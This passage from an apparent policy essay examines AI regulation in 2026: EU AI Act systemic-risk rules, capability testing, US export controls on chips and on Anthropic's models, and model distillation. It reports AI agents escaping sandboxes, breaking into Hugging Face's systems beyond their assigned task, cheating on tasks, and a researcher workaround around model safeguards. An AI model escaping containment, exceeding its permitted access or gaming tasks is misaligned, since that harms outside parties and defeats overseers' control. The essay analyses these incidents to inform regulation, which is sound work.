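A sceptic could attribute all this to bad security. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents but gave them a shared service and shared credentials. It also set them impossible tasks, switched off safeguards and continued after a warning. A law requiring companies to isolate dangerous experiments, respond to alerts and report breaches promptly could have addressed each of these failures. Lawmakers could write it without a theory of what general-purpose agents can do, just as they can regulate chemical plants without a general theory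 of chemistry. California's complaint makes a similar argument and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction.

Much of the evidence supports this reading. OpenAI concludes that basic security measures, such as giving each user as little access as possible, remain vital. It later found that running the models with ChatGPT's software and instructions could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test by a factor of more than 100. It also ran its products' automatic review system on some of the agents' records, and the system flagged many dangerous actions.

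A hundredfold reduction in the rate of break-ins may still leave many across millions of runs. The rate should be even lower in most office work, which gives an agent less reason to break into anything than a hacking test does. But the spreadsheet case shows that an agent may try to break in just because a file is blocked.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has also reported similar incidents in which agents escaped from sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. This makes it harder to blame one laboratory's habits and strengthens the case for a general rule over a lawsuit against OpenAI alone. A sceptic could still blame poor security across the whole industry.

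The agents' abilities are a stronger argument against the sceptic. They escaped through previously unknown flaws, including a new one after OpenAI had fixed those it found in early July. An ordinary program under test does not search for a way out, so a sandbox that contains it may not contain a capable agent. METR also found agents that recognised the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence, writing in a personal capacity.

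Existing security duties would also need to cover harm that a company causes to outsiders. They mostly require a company to protect its own systems and its customers' data from outsiders, but in this case outsiders were the ones who needed protection, and by OpenAI's account its customers' data was never affected. Legislators could write a duty to contain experiments, as they have for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Those laboratories use stricter containment for more dangerous organisms, and an AI company would likewise have to know what a model can do before deciding how strong the sandbox should be.

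## The EU's separate rules for the most capable models

One part of the AI Act applies whatever a system is for. A company that sells one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in the EU must look for serious dangers in the model itself, whether customers use it to book flights or to run a power station. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, lawmakers added these capability-based rules late in the negotiations, to a law that otherwise borrows heavily from product safety legislation. The rules come much closer than the high-risk list to covering agents that break into computers while working on another task.

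### How a model qualifies

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, and excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 made this definition more precise. One criterion is whether training took at least 10^23 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs), according to a legal blog's summary, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

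Providers of most of these models have fairly light duties, mainly on documentation and copyright. Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, which *AI Act Documents* defines as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread at scale along the value chain (the firms between a model's developer and its users). It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

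These definitions compare models with one another, so the group they cover changes as models improve. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the group consists of the most advanced models at a given time and any others with an equivalent impact. It adds that society may adapt to increasingly advanced models. This reasoning holds if people have repaired the software flaws that last year's best model could exploit. Otherwise, that model can still break into the same networks, even though newer ones have overtaken it.

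Testing every new model thoroughly would take a long time, so the law uses computing power as a shortcut. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is 100 times the one for a general-purpose model. A provider can contest the presumption. A model below the threshold can still qualify, but only if someone runs tests that show high-impact capabilities and acts on the results.

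The 10^25 threshold may cover too many models. The Code of Practice sets out how providers can comply, and the experts who chaired the drafting of its safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow that chapter. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it or add measures of capability. The official text still had the same figure in July 2026. The threshold can also miss small but capable models such as o1-mini.

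### Where the number of users counts

The European Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Most of the criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act concern the model itself, including its benchmark results, its autonomy and the tools it can use. In its answers to common questions, the Commission says autonomy or tool use can be decisive, which matters for models that run agents.

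The remaining criteria concern reach. Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market because of its reach once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The number of registered end users also counts. No other trigger in the Act depends so clearly on aggregate use. A provider could acquire new duties by signing up its 10,000th business customer, even if neither the model nor any customer's use of it had changed.

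But the figure of 10,000 is not enough to classify a model. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page calls for an overall assessment of the criteria, so a popular but weak model might stay outside the rules. If the Commission designated such a model for its reach alone, the provider could argue that the model poses no systemic risk, because the Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced capabilities.

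Counting registered users could also understate a model's reach. A firm that builds an agent on another company's model and sells it to 10,000 travel agencies might appear in the model provider's records as one business user. People who download a model and run it themselves may not register with anyone.

### What providers must do

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by attacking them as a malicious user would. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering. The voluntary Code of Practice is the best guide to what these duties mean in practice, though companies can choose another way to comply.

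A company that signs the Code must always assess four named risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack with such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
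- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The company must also search for other systemic risks. The Code gives examples, including risks to public mental health, non-discrimination and economic security, and risks from concentration of power. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a provider must keep assessing and reducing risks until all are acceptable.

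Testing must reflect how people will use the model. If the provider expects customers to connect it to a mailbox, a browser and a program that runs code, it has to test the model with similar tools. The provider must also put at least as much effort into getting dangerous results from the model as a plausible attacker would, and give testers a version with as few safeguards as possible. Outside evaluators normally have to test the model as well. If the model later gains tools that materially change what it can do, the provider must update its risk report.

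The provider then decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each named risk, it must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and leave a safety margin. If a risk is unacceptable, the provider must deal with it before going ahead with developing, selling or using the model, and it may have to withdraw a model already on sale.

Under the Code, each company, rather than the legislature, chooses the threshold, measures its own model against it and explains the result to the AI Office. A cautious company might therefore hold back a model that a less cautious one would sell. The AI Office can dispute the company's reasoning, but it has to find the weakness in a document the company wrote.

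After release, the provider must keep collecting information, for example from user feedback, known malware or privacy-preserving analysis of requests. If it sells products that use its own model, it must monitor those too. For its most capable models, it normally sends the AI Office an updated report at least every six months.

Serious incidents have much shorter deadlines, which start when the provider learns that its model was involved. The provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach about three months after it happened. If the target had been a European government website, a signatory would have had five days to report the breach after discovering its model's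 role. The report would have gone to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities, but the chapter doesn't separately require the signatory to tell the victim.

Providers must also include in their incident reports related patterns they have found through monitoring, such as aggregate data on near misses. One blocked break-in may mean little, but a report of 400 similar attempts in a month would show the AI Office that many deployments share a problem.

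The Code also requires a company to decide who is responsible for these risks. It recommends that a board committee oversee them and that the senior manager who supports and monitors risk management not also run research or products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) says that this division of roles needs more clarification than the rest of the commitment and offers a checklist. Clearer roles might have helped OpenAI's leaders respond to the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack.

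### What capability tests can show

These duties are useful only if tests give a reasonable idea of what a model can do in the world. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, to test whether models could hack a well-protected target on their own. The institute's engineers planned the network against likely threats, reviewed its security design and left no deliberate way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. As recently as April, the institute had reported the first success by any model on its simulation of a small, weakly defended network.

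GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated technical problem stopped the 12th, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). If the runs were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's results would mean, with 95% confidence, that its chance of success under these conditions was at least 78%.

The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards against hacking, and its technical summary, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026), states that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. That model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated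 $50 in computing. Alert defenders at a real company might have stopped it, but at that price an attacker could afford to try many companies.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, the hardest test, yet it was one of the two models involved in the break-in at Hugging Face. The comparison is imperfect, because an unreleased prototype carried out most of that attack, hundreds of agents took part, and the target was a different network. Even so, a regulator who took those failures as evidence that Sol was safe would have been badly mistaken.

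In biology, evidence suggests that tests on a computer can exaggerate what a model enables people to do. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models without their usual safety filters. Such models had already outperformed experts on written biology tests.

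Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. More AI users succeeded at growing cells (69%, against 55%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. The models often suggested incorrect genetic sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

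Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues later analyzed all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it doesn't measure how much today's models would help.

The hacking test more closely resembled the harm it was meant to predict, because an AI agent can carry out a whole cyberattack on a computer, while a person who wants to make a virus still has to handle cells and equipment. Trials with people can measure the effect of that hands-on work, and the Code lists them among its examples of suitable tests, but they are slow. This one lasted twice as long as the 20 working days that the Code gives as a reasonable minimum for most tests.

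### Which dangers the model rules would catch

The table shows how the rules apply to cases of each kind of danger, assuming that every model involved has systemic risk as the Act defines it, and that its provider sells it in the EU and follows the Code.

| Case | Would the rules cover it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| An office agent breaks into a supplier's server | Mostly | The provider must test the model's hacking ability, however customers use it |
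| Break-in at Hugging Face | Probably for GPT-5.6 Sol, unclear for the prototype | Cyber offence and loss of control are named risks |
| Extortion and espionage with Claude Code | Yes | Cyber offence is a named risk, and monitoring continues after release |
| Dating apps with AI personas | Partly | Manipulation is a named risk, but the studio used several developers' models |
| A chatbot update that flatters users | Uncertain | The provider may not consider the risk specific to advanced capabilities |
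| Twenty employers sharing one hiring model | Uncertain | The provider would have to identify the risk itself |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Barely | Each provider assesses only its own models |

The rules work best for dangers that come from what an agent can do wherever it runs. Rewriting the office agent's sales material would not change the duties of the model's provider, which would have to test for hacking ability either way. Tests do not guarantee safety, and a single break-in at a supplier is smaller than the large-scale attacks the Code is meant to address. But a provider that limited the model's ability to carry out large attacks would probably prevent some small ones too.

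The rules fit the Hugging Face case less exactly. The prototype may fall outside the definition of a general-purpose AI model, because OpenAI used it for research and never meant to release it. The Code recommends sandboxes mainly to stop a model from copying itself outside the company, and a sandbox that prevents this could still let an agent attack somebody else's servers. The duty to use a model only if its risks are acceptable is broader, and would be a better basis for a complaint.

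The Code does more than the rest of the Act to address harm assembled from ordinary tasks. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act itself contains relatively little on malicious misuse, while the Code requires extensive measures to prevent it. A provider that analyses patterns of use can connect tasks that an attacker has spread over many sessions, but it cannot see what the attacker does with another company's model. The Code names interactions between AI models as a source of risk but does not require providers to pool their records of customers' activity.

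Accumulated harm is harder for these rules to reach. Let D(m) be all the deployments that use model m, and suppose for simplicity that their risks add up. The total for the model is then

R(m) = Σ r(d), summed over every d in D(m).

The high-risk test does not add up harms in this way. The Code allows for it, because the number of users counts as a source of risk, and a risk that grows with a model's reach is more likely to be systemic. The provider of the chatbot that harms five people a day could therefore consider all 1,825 cases a year together.

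However, the Code counts a risk as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, and a weak chatbot can flatter a distressed user as well as a strong one can. The provider could therefore argue that such harm is serious but not systemic. The chairs who led the drafting would probably agree, since they want the Commission to focus on risks specific to the most capable models. The counterargument is that better models are more persuasive and attract more users, but a provider would have little reason to make it, since that would mean arguing for extra duties for itself.

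Even a provider that accepts responsibility for R(m) only has to add up the harm from its own model. If five companies' chatbots each harm one person a day, the public still suffers 1,825 cases a year, but each company has only 365 to report. The AI Office could combine the figures if the companies counted the same things, but the Code does not set a common way to count them.

### Models and firms outside the rules

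A model trained with 10^24 operations would be at a tenth of the threshold for the presumption. Its developer would still have to comply if the model were as capable as the most advanced ones, but the Commission might not find out until someone tested it. A small model built only for hacking could also fall outside these rules. If it could do little else, it would not be a general-purpose AI model, and hacking is not on the high-risk list either.

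The rules cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they pose systemic risk. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the Act's exemption for open-source models does not extend to models with systemic risk. The provider must therefore assess the model fully before release. Afterwards, it cannot recall the copies, replace safeguards that someone has removed or monitor what people do with the model on their own computers. It can watch public forums and known malware for signs of misuse, as the Code suggests, but it may be unable to stop the misuse it finds.

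The Code's remedy is to delay publishing a model for download. A provider can first offer it only through its own servers and see how people use it. This would do little about existing models, such as the local ones that run the surveillance platform in Mali. The Code also doesn't require providers to guard a model against theft if a more capable one can already be downloaded, since a thief would gain little.

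A small firm that builds an agent on another company's model usually has no duties under the model rules, and only light ones under the rest of the Act if the agent is not on the high-risk list. The model's provider must test the model with the tools it expects customers to use, but it only has to consider integrations it knows about. If a five-person company links 50 copies of the model and connects them to a hospital's heating controls, the provider's tests may not have covered anything similar. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents make this problem worse, because model providers, system providers and users each lack information that the others have.

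### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) wrote that this new power made Brussels "the world's top AI regulator". Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission. The later deadline applies to GPT-4o, the model behind the flattering update.

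The AI safety unit that Stan described had 36 people. The Code's chairs had called for 100, and for 200 to work on the Act as a whole. If only 15 companies have to comply, the unit has more than two people for each. If the number of models grows to 200, each employee will be responsible for five or six models and, for many of them, a new report every six months.

The chairs also worried about whom the Commission could hire. They praised its technical staff but recommended higher pay and faster recruitment, as at Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no AI law to enforce. They also found that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following frontier developments. That is a serious weakness because the system defines its targets by comparison with the most advanced models.

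By early December 2026, the clearest public sign of enforcement was the Commission's request for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. No fine or recall seems to have followed, but four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case, so this is weak evidence about whether the powers will work. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary, although it has sought outside help with testing their safety and security.

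### Whether the model rules are really risk-based

A legal objection to these rules is that they abandon the risk-based approach the Act is supposed to follow. On this view, a risk-based law regulates the uses of a technology, not the technology itself. A general-purpose model has no particular use, so nobody can estimate its risk in the ordinary way. The Act also defines systemic risk by the effect on the EU market or society, not by probability and severity. The 10^25 threshold adds to the problem, because computing power does not measure danger and the figure was partly a political compromise. France and Germany had wanted to protect their own AI start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

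The Code partly answers this criticism by naming four risks that every provider must assess and requiring an estimate of the probability and severity of each. But a provider can express its estimate as a single word such as "moderate", which gives the AI Office little to compare with another company's result. The computing-power threshold creates only a presumption, and Article 51 requires the Commission to change it when necessary to keep up with the technology. These provisions defend the law better than they defend the Commission's use of it so far.

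The complaint about regulating technology rather than its uses is less convincing after the incidents of 2026. An OpenAI agent tried to get around its internet restrictions while filling in a spreadsheet, a use for which the estimated risk would have been close to zero. The high-risk list does not rest on measured probabilities either, so the demand for numbers is an objection to both parts of the Act. The Commission could partly meet that demand by using its power to add benchmarks to Article 51, starting with hacking, where the tests are already fairly realistic.

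## Dual-use export controls and the 2026 order on Anthropic's models

Export controls are much older than AI law, and they combine rules about what a product can do with rules about who will use it and why. They require sellers to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to foreigners. Many of these items are "dual-use", with both civilian and military uses, like the sensors and oxygen equipment that the buyer in Moscow wanted. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. In 2026 the department applied its powers to the total number of AI chips going to China, to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad and, for 18 days in June, to two of Anthropic's models.

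### Control lists and end-use controls

Export control lists describe items by their technical parameters. The US list covers advanced AI chips partly through their "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A chip with a high enough TPP is on the list whether the buyer wants to design missiles or recommend films. This makes the list a capability-based rule, although exporters usually need a licence only for certain destinations.

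An end-use control restricts an export because of who will use the item or for what purpose, and it can cover items that are on no control list. Part 744 of the US Export Administration Regulations sets such controls for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, military and military-intelligence uses, and companies the government has named. A seller may need no licence to export an industrial pump to a dairy, but must get one if it knows the pump is for a chemical weapons plant.

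Article 4 of the EU's Regulation 2021/821 works in much the same way. An exporter needs authorisation for an unlisted item if its national authority has told it that the item may be meant for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or as a part in illegally exported military goods. An exporter that already knows of such a purpose must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require authorisation.

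End-use controls resemble deployment-based rules in that the same pump may be acceptable in one setting and not in another. But the EU AI Act determines a system's purpose mainly from what its provider writes about it, whereas an end-use control depends on what the seller knows about the buyer. Under US rules, "knowledge" includes awareness that a prohibited use is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by ignoring warning signs or printing "not for military use" on the box.

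This makes end-use controls harder to evade in theory but more expensive to follow, because the seller has to find out who the buyer is, who owns it, what it plans to do and who else will have access. A chip maker with 50 large customers can ask them, but a company with millions of subscribers would find that much harder.

The government can also supply the knowledge by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a particular export needs a licence. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that BIS is using these letters more often, and that Nvidia received some in 2025 about sales to China. A letter takes effect without public consultation and binds only the company that receives it.

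According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026), BIS introduced a licence requirement for certain end users of advanced chips in November 2023. In January 2025, under a new framework, it moved the requirement for the most powerful chips to a destination-based section of the rules. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, exporters were unsure whether the older requirement still applied. BIS has since confirmed that it does, for companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, wherever those companies operate.

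### A cap on total chip shipments

Export licensing normally looks at one transaction at a time, like the threshold test for r(d). BIS added a cumulative test in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, such as Nvidia's H200. BIS previously applied a presumption of refusal to licences for selling these chips to China or Macau. It now reviews applications case by case if they meet several conditions, one of which depends on earlier sales.

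Let U be the amount of a product that US customers have received since it went on sale, and C the total amount exported to China and Macau. The condition is

C ≤ 0.5 × U.

If US customers have received 1,000,000 units, the limit for China and Macau is 500,000. The binding text measures both amounts in TPP, but the ratio is the same when the chips are identical. At 16,000 TPP per chip, roughly the score of an H200, the US total is 16 billion TPP and the limit is 8 billion.

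Suppose that 480,000 units have already gone to China and a hospital there orders 30,000 more for medical research. The order would bring the total to 510,000, so the application fails the condition. The same order would have met the condition when the total was 440,000. The outcome changed only because of other buyers' purchases, which a rule that judges each deployment separately cannot take into account.

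The limit rises with US sales, so selling another 100,000 units in the United States would allow 50,000 more in China. It applies to each product separately, so two chips with US sales of 1,000,000 each would allow a combined 1,000,000 in China. Officials may still refuse an application that meets the condition, and one that fails it faces the old presumption of refusal rather than automatic refusal.

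BIS says the conditions are meant to keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States and to protect American customers' supply. The cap therefore limits China's share of the chips, not the harm anyone could do with them. If US sales doubled, the permitted total would double too, although the chips would be just as useful for designing weapons.

Adding up chips is fairly easy. A manufacturer knows how many it has sold, and an independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment. BIS expected only about 100 extra applications a year. However, the chip total leaves out smuggled chips, and a distributor might need the manufacturer's figures to prove that it is within the limit.

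In the application, the exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use, describe the buyer's physical security and procedures for checking its own customers, and list remote users connected with any of eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A buyer that rents out computing power must not give undisclosed users the weights of models trained on the chips. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model. A single licence can thus depend on a chip's capability, the total already exported and the purpose of the sale.

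### Model weights and rented chips

The US government had tried to control both total computing power and model weights a year earlier. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the Diffusion Rule. According to a BIS question-and-answer page, countries had allocations of total computing power, and chips approved under a licence would count against the host country's allocation. Some approved data centre companies had their own allocations or did not count towards the country's total.

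According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models to any country if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in California's vetoed bill. The rule exempted models whose weights anyone could download.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. The rescission removed the control-list entry for model weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS never enforced the 10^26 threshold, so the threshold stopped no exports.

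The regulation that rescinded it also dealt with a gap in the chip controls. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could still rent time on them in another country. In its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau says it wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. (An executive order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in US regulations of this kind.)

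*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the new end-use control, which is based on the total computing power supplied. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from China or the other listed countries. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12,000,000 TPP, or about 750 chips at 16,000 TPP each. If a data centre crosses the threshold later, its owner or operator may need a licence then, even if they had no part in the original sale.

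The calculation covers all such customers of a data centre, and of several data centres if they are linked and work as one. But if a Chinese company rented 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centres, it would have 7,000 chips and none of the ten would reach the threshold. This would be inconvenient for training one large model, which needs fast connections between chips, but it could work well for running many copies of a trained model.

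The rule also makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies. Data centres can supply any amount of computing power for these systems because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The same chips could train a language model, so someone has to check what the customer runs on them.

### The June 2026 order

In June 2026, the government used export controls to restrict access to an AI model for the first time. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public, which was essentially the more restricted Mythos 5 with added safeguards. HSF Kramer says Anthropic had shown the government the model before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks. On 2 June, the president had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary pre-release review of advanced models, lasting up to 30 days.

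Then an American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The workaround would have let users find unknown weaknesses in software and write code to exploit them.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is informed" letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to Fable or Mythos. The requirement also covered foreign citizens working for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer.

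The order left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic had to turn them off for everyone worldwide. The company could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time (The Next Web, 2026), so it could not limit the shutdown to the users the order covered.

On 26 June a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt Fable 5, the model the general public had been using.

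The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access worldwide. While the controls were in place, the company changed its privacy policy to say that it might collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. Anthropic had cooperated with the government instead of suing. HSF Kramer thinks cooperating may resolve such disputes faster, though a company that has to reach agreement with its regulator within days is not in a strong bargaining position.

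### An end-use control that applied to every use

The order was based partly on section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be diverted to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. But the order covered all foreigners and all purposes, so a Canadian employee drafting a legal brief needed the same licence as a Russian intelligence officer planning a cyberattack. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to use such grounds for a worldwide requirement that applies regardless of country or end use.

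The government's other legal basis was a section of the 2018 Export Control Reform Act on "emerging and foundational technologies", which allows interim controls on technology essential to national security. This section fits a blanket order better because it depends on the technology, not the user. The paradox therefore affects only one of the government's two legal bases, but in practice the order worked much more like a capability-based rule than an end-use control.

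The practical argument for such a broad order was that one limited to Chinese and Russian users might have been easy to evade, because customers can hide their location or pass a model's answers to someone else. Mayer Brown also accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for its concern about foreign military intelligence. But if the danger came from those abilities, a control list entry based on them would have targeted it more directly and applied to every developer with a similar model. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could still add such an entry, in a temporary category of the list, once it has identified the relevant technical parameters.

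Instead, the government dealt with companies individually. HSF Kramer cites reports that the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and begin with approved organisations. A licence requirement for foreign users would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in about two weeks later, because no foreign user was involved.

### Whether remote access is an export

The legality of the June order depends partly on whether a company "exports" a model by letting people use it over the internet. The model's weights stay on the company's servers, and the user receives only text. For years BIS had said that similar services were not exports. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a January 2009 opinion on cloud computing, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. Foreigners could also use software on an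 American server as long as they did not download it or receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology.

Mayer Brown also points out that the letter to Anthropic did not identify any item for which Fable or Mythos was necessary. This matters because export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, such as the instructions for making a particular engine. The definition does include the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, long before anyone had such AI models in mind.

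The government could reply that the old opinions concerned a different kind of service. Customers who rent a computer or use accounting software must still supply most of the expertise themselves, whereas a capable AI model can find a weakness in a network and write the code to exploit it. An agency can also change its interpretation of its own rules, but the government's case would be more convincing if BIS had announced and explained the change before giving a company 90 minutes to comply.

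Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would settle much of the question. The bill would let the Commerce Department regulate foreigners' access to controlled items through a network, whether deliberate or negligent, if the commerce secretary finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The department would have to inform congressional committees of planned regulations but would not need their approval.

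Critics of the June order take the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from the office of one of the bill's Senate sponsors, seems to agree, and says that the 2018 act does not explicitly address remote access. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

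The bill passed the House on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* page. It then went to the Senate's banking committee. There seems to have been no action since 13 January, the last date listed on Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* page. On 26 June, two members of the House introduced a narrower Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. One of them, Josh Gottheimer, said in *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) that adversaries were "simply renting what they can't buy".

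A court might have answered the question sooner. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an American litigation software company with staff in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The company said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was integral to its platform. It also argued that the order went beyond the 2018 act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

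Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so no judge ruled on the argument. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of Legion's lawyers says the case was about whether an agency could shut down AI services "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The government could send another such letter, and the recipient would have no court decision to rely on.

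The November rule on data centres narrows the old position that remote access falls outside export law, but Wiley does not think it overturns that position entirely. The rule requires a licence to export or transfer chips meant for remote use, so BIS did not have to declare every online service an export. Morrison Foerster warns that the rule also contains contestable claims about whether some earlier data centre arrangements were legal.

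### Copying a model through ordinary questions

The 2026 measures dealt with large quantities of chips and with individual users of a model. Copying a model through distillation takes a large number of queries, each of which can be completely ordinary. A developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic uses the term "illicit distillation" for secretly copying another company's model on an industrial scale.

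Anthropic's September 2026 report attributes over 151 million exchanges with Claude to the Chinese company Alibaba and gives separate figures for four other Chinese developers.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
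| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume their activity lasted the full three months. The figures come from a competitor of all five companies and do not show how much each company's models improved. Some of the activity also served other purposes. Alibaba, for example, used Claude to help build its own research software.

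Alibaba's system added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. The company saved the results and used them to help train its Qwen models. At the peak, nearly 3 million requests a day came from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of at most about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds, a rate a busy programmer's agent could easily reach.

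In other cases, the questions came from real people with no interest in copying anything. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, passed off Claude's answers as those of its own Kimi model, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests over one ten-day period. DeepSeek did much the same with selected users of coding tools. An examiner who read these requests one at a time would have found customers asking for help with their work.

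Screening requests for dangerous subjects would not have solved the problem either. In its experiments, Anthropic found that a distilled model could help people gain dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. The distilled model inherits some of Claude's general reasoning ability but not its safeguards. If this is right, distillation is a form of assembled harm in which millions of harmless answers together produce a capable model without safeguards.

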